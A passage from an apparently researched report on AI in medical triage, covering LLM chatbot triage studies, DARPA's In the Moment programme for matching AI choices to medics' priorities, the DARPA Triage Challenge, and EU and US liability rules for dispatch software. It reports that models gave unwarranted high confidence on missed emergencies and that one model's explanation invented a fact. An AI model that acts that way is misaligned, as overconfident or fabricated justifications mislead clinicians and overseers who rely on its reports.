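None of these studies changed only the patient's age. Halıcı and colleagues report that under-triage rose from 5.4% of patients under 45 to 18.1% of those aged 65 and over, and suggest that such models may be less reliable for older people. But 42% of the older patients were urgent, compared with 9% of the younger ones, so the model had far more urgent patients to miss. It identified 63.5% of the urgent older patients and 58.7% of the urgent younger ones. The rise in under-triage therefore seems to come mainly from the larger share of urgent patients in the older group,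 and is weak evidence that age itself lowered anyone's priority.

Code that never receives a patient's race can't respond to it, but it can still work less well for one group, as SOFA did for Black patients. A test that only swaps patient details would therefore miss some kinds of unfairness.

### Chatbots that tell people where to seek care

ChatGPT Health, which became available to the public in January 2026, gives patients advice that no clinician has checked. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked it to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately. It under-triaged in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and over-triaged in 83 of its 128 responses to cases that patients could manage at home (65%).

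The first figure received wide attention, but it is based on only four cases of asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. It seems to recognise familiar emergencies but make more errors on those that are dangerous because of how they may develop.

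In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same four emergency cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt. It rose to 50% when they rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases by choosing one letter.

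The free answers were less alarming than that 50% suggests. The models typically told the patient to get care the same day, and to go to an emergency department if a test was abnormal or they couldn't do the test. The four-point scale had no same-day option, so the LLM judges recorded these answers as care within 24 to 48 hours. The format had the opposite effect on a different asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers but never chose the matching letter in 25 forced answers.

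Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the original failure rate comes from how it was measured. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Both can be right, since the test can be a poor estimate of how often the advice fails and still understate failures in actual use. The physician who reviewed some of the newer models' answers also doubted that the asthma case needed an emergency department, so part of the dispute is over the correct answer.

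A call-taker using MPDS has to ask certain questions before choosing a code. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether LLMs ask questions when they need to. They rebuilt 500 medical conversations so that patients revealed information in stages. At each stage, they scored 11 models on whether they asked a question, suggested self-care, recommended a routine appointment or sent the person for urgent care. The main test used 269 stages. The models ran once with only the patient's words and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

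| Model | Under-triage | Over-triage | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% → 4.5% | 34.9% → 39.4% | 15.7% → 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% → 4.8% | 32.7% → 33.1% | 19.6% → 13.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 56.5% → 42.8% | 7.1% → 11.2% | 45.1% → 37.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 4.5% → 6.7% | 44.2% → 33.1% | 5.9% → 19.6% |

The figures before each arrow are results without the instruction, and the figures after it are results with the instruction. No planner chose the balance of errors in any row. GPT-5.5 tended to send people for care they didn't need, while Gemini Pro missed more than a third of urgent cases. The same short instruction made GPT-5.5 miss fewer urgent cases but made Gemini Flash Lite miss 10 of 51 instead of 3. A service therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

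When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 19% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. They usually recommended a routine appointment instead. Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to help write the cases and to classify the answers, which could affect comparisons between models. Human reviewers agreed with its classifications 85% to 95% of the time, so misclassification alone can't explain how rarely the models asked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found questions in 37% of free answers, but a test with one message and one reply gives the patient no chance to respond.

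### Repeated questions and newer models

Newer models still give different answers when a case is repeated, and it is hard to tell how much they have improved since GPT-4 because researchers have measured repeatability in different ways. Halıcı and colleagues ran 500 patients' cases twice and got the same urgent or non-urgent result for 96.8% of them. Their input had a fixed order and included vital signs, which probably helped. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases through GPT-5.2 20 times each, and on average 85% of a case's runs gave its most common ESI level. GPT-5.2 would reach that average if it gave half the cases the same level every time and gave the other half their most common level in only 70% of runs. So the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was steadier than GPT-4, which was fully consistent for about half of its combinations.

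*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent test, which ran in July 2026. The researchers asked three consumer chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, then repeated the questions about ten days later. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

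| Chatbot | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, emergencies | Consistent on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 84.7% |

Even the best of the three under-triaged four of the 50 emergencies. Xiao and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites, where a company can change a model without notice, so some of the inconsistency may come from updates between the two rounds. They conclude that these chatbots should not decide emergency triage on their own. None of the studies here tested a model released after July 2026, and later models may do better.

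A service could tolerate some errors if it knew which answers to check, but a model's stated confidence doesn't identify them. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked for a confidence rating with each answer. About 96% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. Running each case several times and sending any disagreement to a person might work better, but it would still miss errors that a model makes every time. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the asthma case without test results and let them answer freely, none of the 12 answers was scored as an emergency.

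## DARPA's In the Moment: matching an AI to a medic's priorities

Most tests of LLMs in triage compare the model's answer with a correct one that specialists chose or worked out from a protocol. In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), concerns choices that its planners believe have no correct answer. Two experienced medics can agree about how badly each casualty is hurt and still disagree about whom to treat first. The programme's researchers measure how a person makes such choices, build an AI that chooses the same way, and test whether people would hand decisions over to it.

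DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) calls such decisions difficult and says people must make them quickly, without all the facts, and while weighing conflicting values. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, said that a single fixed set of risk values would not work for the military because combat and a commander's intent both change quickly.

The programme took its approach to evaluation from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so developers compare the software's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the outline falls within that range, they count the software as comparable to a human. The comparison with triage is imperfect. Experts' outlines should cluster around the organ's real edge, but medics' choices between an injured attacker and an injured victim may not cluster at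 all. A choice within the medics' range shows only that some expert would make it.

### From a medic's choices to a profile

Decision-making attributes are tendencies that affect how someone chooses when the medical facts don't settle the matter. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of 62 triage scenarios that cognitive scientists wrote for the programme. The six attributes come from earlier psychological research and interviews with triage experts.

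| Attribute | What a person with a high level does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rule even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Ignores group, identity and past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers predictable results, even if the expected result is somewhat worse | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
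| Moral desert | Favours people who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to do the most good for the whole group | 21 |

Later trials with American military medics used four attributes. Merit focus is close to moral desert, and affiliation focus means favouring casualties from one's own unit. Personal safety is how strongly a medic prioritises their own safety in danger. "Search or stay" is the tendency to look for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

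To measure these attributes, researchers give a medic a series of scenarios and record the choices. A medic who repeatedly treats a victim before the attacker gets a high score for merit focus. Researchers can measure how strong this tendency is by varying how much worse the attacker's injuries are and recording when the medic switches to treating the attacker first.

The researchers also give the AI scenarios and calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely its choices match the target. In Hu and colleagues' simple version, a choice scores 1 if it has the target level of the attribute (high or low) and 0 if it does not. They average the scores within each attribute, then across the six attributes. There are seven times as many scenarios about utilitarianism as about protocol focus, so one answer about utilitarianism can move the overall score by only 0.8 percentage points, compared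 with 5.6 for one about protocol focus.

### A thief and the person who tried to stop them

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same AI chooses different casualties under two settings. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no profile, the language model treated the thief first because of those injuries. When instructed to give high weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first because that person had more "moral merit".

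In that test the model read a description of the profile and made the choice itself. Kitware, which built the system, later separated rating from choosing. In the method that Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe, the LLM receives a definition of an attribute and five similar examples with known scores. It writes out its reasoning, then rates every option from 0 to 1 for that attribute. Ordinary code compares the ratings with the target profile and picks the option with the smallest distance, where

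distance = √Σ(rating − target)², summed over the attributes.

Suppose the thief also belongs to the medic's own unit, and the LLM gives these invented ratings:

| Option | Merit focus | Affiliation focus |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Treat the other person first | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Two medics score 0.8 for merit focus, but one scores 0.3 for affiliation focus and the other 1.0. For the less loyal medic, the distance is √(0.7² + 0.6²) = 0.92 for treating the thief and √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 for treating the other person, so the AI picks the other person. For the more loyal medic, the distance is 0.71 for the thief and 0.91 for the other person, so the AI picks the thief.

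A reviewer can inspect each rating, and a user can change the target without running the LLM again. But the formula has no term for how badly each person is hurt. If the thief were bleeding to death and the other person had a broken wrist, the LLM might raise the merit rating for treating the other person first from 0.9 to 1.0, because that choice would now show an extreme concern with merit. The less loyal medic's AI would still treat the other person first, at a distance of 0.28. A designer could prevent this by making urgency one of the attributes, or by using the profile only to choose between casualties in the same triage category.

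Adams and colleagues tested the method on general moral questions and on preferences between chatbot answers, so their results do not show how well it works in triage.

### How well models follow a profile

Hu and colleagues tested simple instructions on small language models from 2023. Without a description of the target, Llama 2 13B matched high targets 49% of the time and low targets 51%. Adding the description raised these figures to 80% and 76%. They then ran each question five times with the description and five times with its opposite, and counted the second set of answers as votes against the choices selected, which raised the figures to 83% and 86%. Falcon 7B, another small model, did not improve overall.

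Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the basic test with newer models. Average accuracy rose from about 50% without a profile to 75% with one for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 74% for a Llama model with 70 billion. On these scenarios, the much larger model was no better at following a profile.

These figures measure whether a model follows instructions about values. The scenario writers labelled the choices themselves and meant the labels to be obvious, so a high score does not show that the AI would match a real medic in a subtle case. It also doesn't show that the model's choices are decent. A model would score 100% on low fairness if it perfectly followed the instructions to favour people with high social status, which include the line "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices".

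The explanations models generate can also mislead. In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, a medic has six casualties and an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three people and leave three to the assistant, or work on all six together. Llama 2, set to high risk aversion, chose to divide them, partly because this would let the medic concentrate on the most critical patients. The scenario does not specify that the medic's three would be the most critical. Kitware presents such explanations as a way to build trust, but a plausible explanation that includes an invented fact could make a medic trust a choice too much.

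### Trials with military medics

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company's aligned AI outperformed unaligned versions and earned higher trust ratings in the programme's first phase, which focused on triage in small military units. The account gives no figures for either result.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a 2026 presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, describes the testing in more detail. The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by an AI with a closely matching profile, one with a very different profile and a baseline AI with no profile. Participants rated how much they trusted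 each one.

Participants gave higher trust ratings to AIs whose choices were closer to their own. The correlation was statistically significant but weak, at 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Alignment therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ratings, and the rest came from other things, such as how trusting each participant was.

Alignment made a larger difference when participants had to choose between an aligned AI and the baseline. Each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned AI by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to 73%. McVay and colleagues report that "delegators" chose the aligned AI in 85% of these decisions, but they do not define the term in the presentation. If it means participants who were willing to delegate to an AI at all, the 85% excludes everyone who would have refused.

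DARPA originally planned to include a human triage professional for comparison, and evaluators would not know which decisions came from the human. McVay and colleagues report comparisons only between AIs, so their results can't show whether medics would delegate to an aligned AI as readily as to a colleague.

The team also tested whether the scenario questions predict behaviour in virtual reality, where participants could move around and choose freely among casualties. The measured attributes predicted the order in which people treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to threats. This is useful evidence that the questions measure something real, though the presentation doesn't include effect sizes.

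British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The researchers measured merit focus, affiliation focus and the weight that medics gave to casualties' future quality and length of life, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. Participants answered desktop scenarios, then worked through simulated mass-casualty incidents in virtual reality. Afterwards they reviewed the choices of a lead "medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it. The "medic" was an AI that the researchers had matched or mismatched to the participants' attributes. Participants learned that it was an AI only after the exercise.

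Hiding the use of AI kept participants' general opinions of AI from affecting the comparison. The trial therefore measured willingness to delegate to an apparently human colleague, and medics may be more reluctant to delegate when they know that a machine is making the decisions. Dstl's March 2026 account includes no results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis was still under way.

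### Conflicting attributes and no approval step

The second phase began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to move from small units to mass-casualty events, but Kitware describes an extension into cybersecurity, where an AI must balance keeping data secret against keeping systems running. The other main change is "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which a person hands over a set of decisions without approving each one. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek expected the research to lead to both fully automated systems and ones that people could override.

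Aligning an AI to several attributes at once is harder because the attributes can favour different casualties, as merit and affiliation did for the loyal medic. Some attributes are also irrelevant to a choice. If every casualty is from the same unit, affiliation should not affect the choice, but a small error in the LLM's affiliation ratings could still change the distances and decide the case. Kitware has therefore added a step that predicts which attributes matter in each scenario. McVay and colleagues found that aligned AIs matched four-attribute profiles from real participants significantly better than the baseline did.

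Kitware gives two versions of the second phase's target, both of which aim to raise a figure from 60% to 85%. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the figure is people's preference for aligned AIs over baseline ones. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), it is the share of human decisions delegated to AI. These goals are very different, because a medic who must pick one of two AIs might choose the aligned one every time and still refuse to let either treat a real casualty. McVay and colleagues' 85% measures preference for aligned AIs over baseline ones.

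### What willingness to delegate can show

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, in contrast to the usual focus on technical measures such as error rates. This willingness is worth measuring because an accurate tool does little good if medics ignore it, and a medic may reasonably refuse to use an AI that abandons patients the medic would never abandon. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as AI "beyond competence", which implies that someone should also establish its medical competence.

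But a medic's willingness to delegate to an AI doesn't show how casualties will fare. A medic who tends to stay with the first casualty while others, still unfound, bleed to death nearby may trust an AI because it makes the same mistake. Whether it is better to stay or search depends partly on how many people are missing and how quickly they will deteriorate. Experts may disagree about this because some of them are wrong, and researchers could simulate many incidents to find out which habit saves more lives.

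Merit focus is different, because counting survivors cannot show whether a victim should be treated before an attacker with equal injuries. Delegation is a more reasonable measure for such choices, though it shows agreement with one person, not that the person is right. For the other attributes, the programme would need to compare outcomes as well as trust. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the goal as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so", but the trials so far have measured only whether people are willing to trust it.

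The best defence of the programme is that an AI with no chosen profile still favours some priorities as a result of its training. Hu and colleagues found that Falcon 7B, given no instructions about attributes, chose the option with the high level of an attribute 61% of the time. This is a strong argument for choosing a profile openly, but it doesn't follow that the profile should copy the priorities of whoever is on duty.

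### Whose priorities should count

The trials mainly use the values of the medic who delegates decisions to the AI. Turek's remark about commander's intent suggests that a commander's values could also count, and these can conflict with the medic's. A commander may want to get lightly wounded soldiers back into action, while the medic wants to treat the worst injured first. In 1943, American physicians gave scarce penicillin to men with gonorrhoea so that they could return to action. McVay and colleagues suggest that a future AI could act as a patient's advocate, taking account of how the patient lives and what they want from treatment.

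Under individual alignment, two soldiers with the same injuries could get different priorities because their medics, whom they did not choose, had different profiles. That already happens without AI, but one medic can reach only a few people. Dstl hopes the technology will let an experienced medic's principles guide the treatment of larger groups, but this would spread that medic's biases as well as their skill.

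Medical ethics has also long tried to keep some of these attributes out of triage. Larrey told surgeons to ignore rank and distinction, and the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Researchers can measure affiliation focus without approving of it, and Dstl's affiliation scenarios involve casualties with comparable injuries. In the thief scenario, however, the AI set to high moral desert passed over the person with the worse injuries.

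*Military Wants AI Decision-Makers To Replace Humans* (2022), an opinion piece on an anti-war website, predicts that such an AI will reflect the views of the highest-ranked officers. The trials have matched AIs to individual medics, but a commander could use the same method to set one profile for everyone. A common profile might be an improvement, since it could rule out favouring one's own unit, and outsiders could examine and debate it. But it would also lose part of the gain in trust because, judging by McVay and colleagues' results, medics whose priorities differ from the profile would be less willing to use the AI.

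DARPA appointed ethics advisers from a University of Maryland research laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation. Their team's work includes giving legal and moral advice, helping with future military policy, and overseeing an ethical development process. Advisers and developers discussed the programme on DARPA's podcast in October 2024. DARPA's summary lists the questions they discussed, including when a person would delegate a life-or-death decision and whether an AI needs to reflect trustworthy people's morals, but not the advisers' conclusions. The 2022 and 2023 announcements do not mention any power for the advisers to reject an attribute.

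Hu and colleagues, who built part of the technology, warn in their discussion of ethics that language models can inherit biases from their training data and that others could align models to malicious aims. They recorded design decisions so that people could review them later. They do not discuss whether casualties or the public would accept the profiles.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA's other large triage project, the DARPA Triage Challenge, deals mostly with questions that have right answers. It is a prize competition for drones, robots and algorithms that find casualties and detect their injuries. According to its rules (DARPA, 2026), the aim is to identify new physiological "signatures" of injury that will help medics sort people quickly and accurately.

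The robotics final took place in Texas in November 2026. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars or out in the open. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won $1.5 million with custom-built drones and three four-legged robots.

The organisers can check a robot's report against known facts. For example, actors wear ordinary fitness sensors so that judges can compare their real heart rates with the robots' estimates, according to Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*. A participant in the same video points out that the robots can't roll a casualty over to look for bleeding on the back, as a medic would.

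DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes the scoring for the part of the final in which machines worked with human medics.

| Weight | What the judges measured |
|---|---|
| 25% | How quickly and accurately machines located casualties |
| 25% | How quickly and accurately machines made the first triage assessment |
| 20% | Share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time |
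| 15% | Accuracy of evacuation priorities |
| 15% | Choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles |

These measures don't record whether a medic liked or trusted the machine, but the designers still had to make value judgements. They gave 15 extra points to teams whose machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the exercise. If those points are on the same 100-point scale, they are worth as much as raising the share of severely injured people treated in time from zero to 75%.

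The 2025 event shows how a scoring rule can encourage under-triage. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a correct report on whether a casualty had severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2, whether the mistake was a missed haemorrhage or a false alarm. If a robot's software estimates a 30% chance of severe bleeding, reporting "absent" has an expected score of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 points, compared with −0.2 for reporting "present". A team trying to win should therefore report "absent", although most medics would want to know about a 30% chance of severe bleeding. A larger penalty for missed bleeding would have brought the scores closer to usual triage priorities.

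The Challenge also had a separate competition for algorithms that predict which patients will need life-saving treatment, such as emergency surgery. Teams trained their models on more than 6,000 trauma-centre cases, according to DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*. In the final, the algorithms had to predict later treatment from the first five minutes of prehospital care, update their predictions as new data arrived, and adjust their recommendations when resources were scarce. DARPA reports that a team called Disruptors won the $1 million first prize. Judges can check results from the first two tasks against the treatment that patients received. The third task also requires a decision about what scarce treatment should achieve, because knowing that two patients need surgery does not determine which of them should get the only free operating theatre.

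## The EU AI Act and who answers for a wrong priority

When software helps put a dying patient too low in the queue, the company that built it, the ambulance service that used it and the call-taker who accepted its advice may all have to answer for the error. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties on the company and the service, and most of them begin long before an emergency call. The United States has no comparable federal law, so responsibility there depends on medical-device rules and on how far each state lets people sue its 911 services.

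### Which emergency tools the Act covers

The Act allows AI in dispatch but classes it as high-risk, so it must meet safety requirements. Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or set priorities among dispatches. It also covers triage systems for emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how officials read that list. Software is high-risk if it listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker, which closely describes Copenhagen's alerts. Software that flags urgent calls in a queue is also high-risk, even if it leaves every decision to a person. A company can't avoid the classification by requiring a human to approve each output, because it depends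 on the system's purpose.

Some tools with similar effects fall outside it. The Commission excludes software that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out relevant keywords, but includes software that detects keywords suggesting a medical emergency. Yet a transcript that leaves out a stroke patient's numb arm could mislead a call-taker as badly as a wrong priority would.

The Act also applies only to AI, defined as software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes programs that simply carry out rules written by people. A program that applies START line by line would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even if its cut-offs were badly chosen. If an LLM extracted the facts from a call and ordinary code then applied START, the Commission would assess the two parts as one system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus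 on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act also excludes systems for exclusively military use, so the Act would not cover a battlefield version of the AI from In the Moment.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
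- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect departures from past decisions, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The provider is the company or public body that develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider judges whether the system qualifies, and it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Amendments in 2026 simplified the information it must register, but authorities can still demand the assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

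The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. A display that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures can qualify because it arranges facts without evaluating them. A tool that scores or ranks cases does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than preparatory work. Seattle's prompts suggesting the nurse line would not count as preparatory if an EU service used them, because they make such a recommendation.

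A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling includes automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health, so it would almost certainly cover the Swedish risk score.

New Orleans's crash tool is a harder case for the exemption. It detects duplicates, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if a caller with news of a second casualty hung up, the tool would have influenced the response, which is a good reason to refuse the exemption.

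### No high-risk duties before December 2027

The high-risk duties for dispatch tools were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Legislators adopted the delay in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

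| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to promote staff's understanding of AI (softened in 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including dispatch |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

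As of December 2026, no European ambulance service has to meet the high-risk duties for a dispatch tool. Systems on the market before those duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, or by the 2030 deadline if they are intended for public authorities. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule. Copenhagen's alerts, in routine use since 2020, could run for almost ten years before the duties apply to them. A tool sold only to private ambulance companies before December 2027 might never have to comply if its design doesn't change significantly.

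The Commission's reading of the list could also change. It published the guidelines as a non-binding draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

### Before a missed emergency

Suppose that in 2028 a company starts selling a tool that listens to emergency calls and recommends one of three priorities. A public ambulance service buys it, and the service's call-takers see each recommendation and make the decision. One evening a man calls about his 63-year-old mother, who is tired, feels sick and has an aching jaw. The tool recommends the lowest priority, and the call-taker accepts it. By the time the crew arrives 70 minutes later, she has died of a heart attack.

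The company's duties should have begun during development. Article 9 requires it to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the tool against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance. Article 10 requires it to use representative data, look for biases, and examine its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A company that trained the tool on hospital admissions should notice at this stage that admission is a poor proxy for needing an ambulance quickly. It should also check whether the tool gives low priorities to heart attacks without chest pain.

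The tool must keep automatic logs and come with instructions that give its accuracy and limits. For most uses in Annex III, including dispatch, the company certifies its own compliance, so no outside body has to test the tool before the service buys it.

The ambulance service is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the current text of the service's duties. The service must follow the company's instructions, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell its staff before introducing the tool and tell patients that they are subject to it. Article 26 does not specify when to tell patients. A general public notice would save time on the call but may not satisfy the duty. As a public body, the service must also check that the tool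 is in the EU database, and may not use it if it is not there.

Article 27 also requires public bodies and private providers of public services to complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using most high-risk systems. The service must describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups it may affect, what harm could result, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The service must then notify the national regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority. For this tool, a useful assessment would cover callers with strong accents or impaired speech, and patients whose symptoms someone else describes.

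### After the death

Once the service learns that the woman died, it and the company each have work to do:

1. The service secures the logs, which should show what the tool recommended and when. It has to keep them for at least six months in any case.
2. It decides whether this was a "serious incident", defined as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm. A low recommendation that the call-taker followed could well be an indirect cause.
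3. If so, it immediately informs the company, and then any importer or distributor and the regulator.
4. The company investigates and reports to the regulator. Under Article 73 it has at most ten days after learning of a death.
5. If the service has reason to think that the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it suspends the tool. It then needs an older protocol to return to, and call-takers who still know how to use it.

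These steps depend on someone connecting the death to the call, which Copenhagen and Seattle were poorly set up to do. Article 26 requires monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the company's instructions don't mention patient outcomes, a service could monitor server failures and never look for missed heart attacks. Six months is also a short time to keep evidence, because a family may need longer to find out that software was involved, let alone start a claim.

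Even a tool that works as designed can miss 15% of emergencies. The definition of a serious incident covers more than malfunctions, so a fatal miss of this kind may count, but the regulator could then regularly receive reports of errors that were already expected. The Commission has drafted separate guidance on reporting serious incidents.

The Act sets no maximum rate of under-triage either. The company chooses the metrics and thresholds, which must be appropriate to the tool's purpose. A company could promise 90% sensitivity without stating how many needless responses it would accept for each additional emergency found. The law can make the company write down its target, but the company may still not disclose that value judgement.

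The Act also does not compensate the family. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and allows claims for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. The family would still have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the death. The company could reply that the tool only provided a recommendation and that a trained person made the decision. Any claim against the service or the call-taker would depend on national law.

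### When American regulators treat the software as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Exempt software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from medical measuring devices.
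2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Until 2026 the FDA's guidance excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. The agency issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January, according to Chen (2026) in *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*. The agency now addresses time-critical software under the fourth criterion, because a professional who must decide at once may have no chance to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to such software is unchanged.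 Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reaches the same conclusion, because the agency still treats such software as a device in several of its examples. A National Law Review commentary found at least one passage that still uses the third criterion, perhaps by oversight.

The FDA has not defined "time-critical". An alert for cardiac arrest surely qualifies, but a score for choosing between two patients who have each waited 45 minutes might not. The third criterion may also be an obstacle because it requires a health professional, and many American call-takers are laypeople who follow a script.

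A dispatch tool that fails the exemption is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. Software that recognises cardiac arrest looks much like a diagnostic aid, while the maker of a nurse-line prompt could argue that the prompt only sorts calls. If the FDA did treat a tool as a device, the manufacturer would have to report deaths the tool may have contributed to, much as a provider must under the EU Act.

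The European test is easier to apply because the Act lists dispatch tools as high-risk, whatever their medical content. The fourth American criterion is more closely related to responsibility because it depends on whether the person who decides can check the advice.

### Suing a 911 service

American 911 services have two main defences against claims. Many states have statutes that shield them from liability for ordinary negligence, so a family has to prove something worse, such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Courts in many states also apply the public duty doctrine, under which a duty owed to everyone gives no individual a right to sue. Courts commonly make an exception when the service promises help to a particular caller and the caller relies on that promise.

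Washington State gives emergency services less legal protection than many jurisdictions do. In *Munich v. Skagit Emergency Communications Center* (2012), an operator told a man whose neighbour had shot at him that a deputy was coming, but coded the call at too low a priority. The neighbour killed him before the deputy arrived, and the state's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), crews went to the wrong building while a man was having a heart attack. The same court held that the public duty doctrine did not protect the city, because the city had already undertaken to help him.

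AI suppliers may share the immunity. A federal statute gives 911 centres and their vendors at least as much protection for mobile and internet calls as state law gives them for landline calls. States could differ on whether a company whose AI tool recommends priorities counts as such a vendor, and on what protection it would have.

Immunity is defensible because dispatchers make many fast decisions on poor information, and few would take the job if each honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. But lawsuits bring out records that nobody would otherwise see. A gross-negligence standard could also encourage dispatchers to defer to software, because a dispatcher who overruled a correct recommendation would look more reckless than one who accepted a wrong one.

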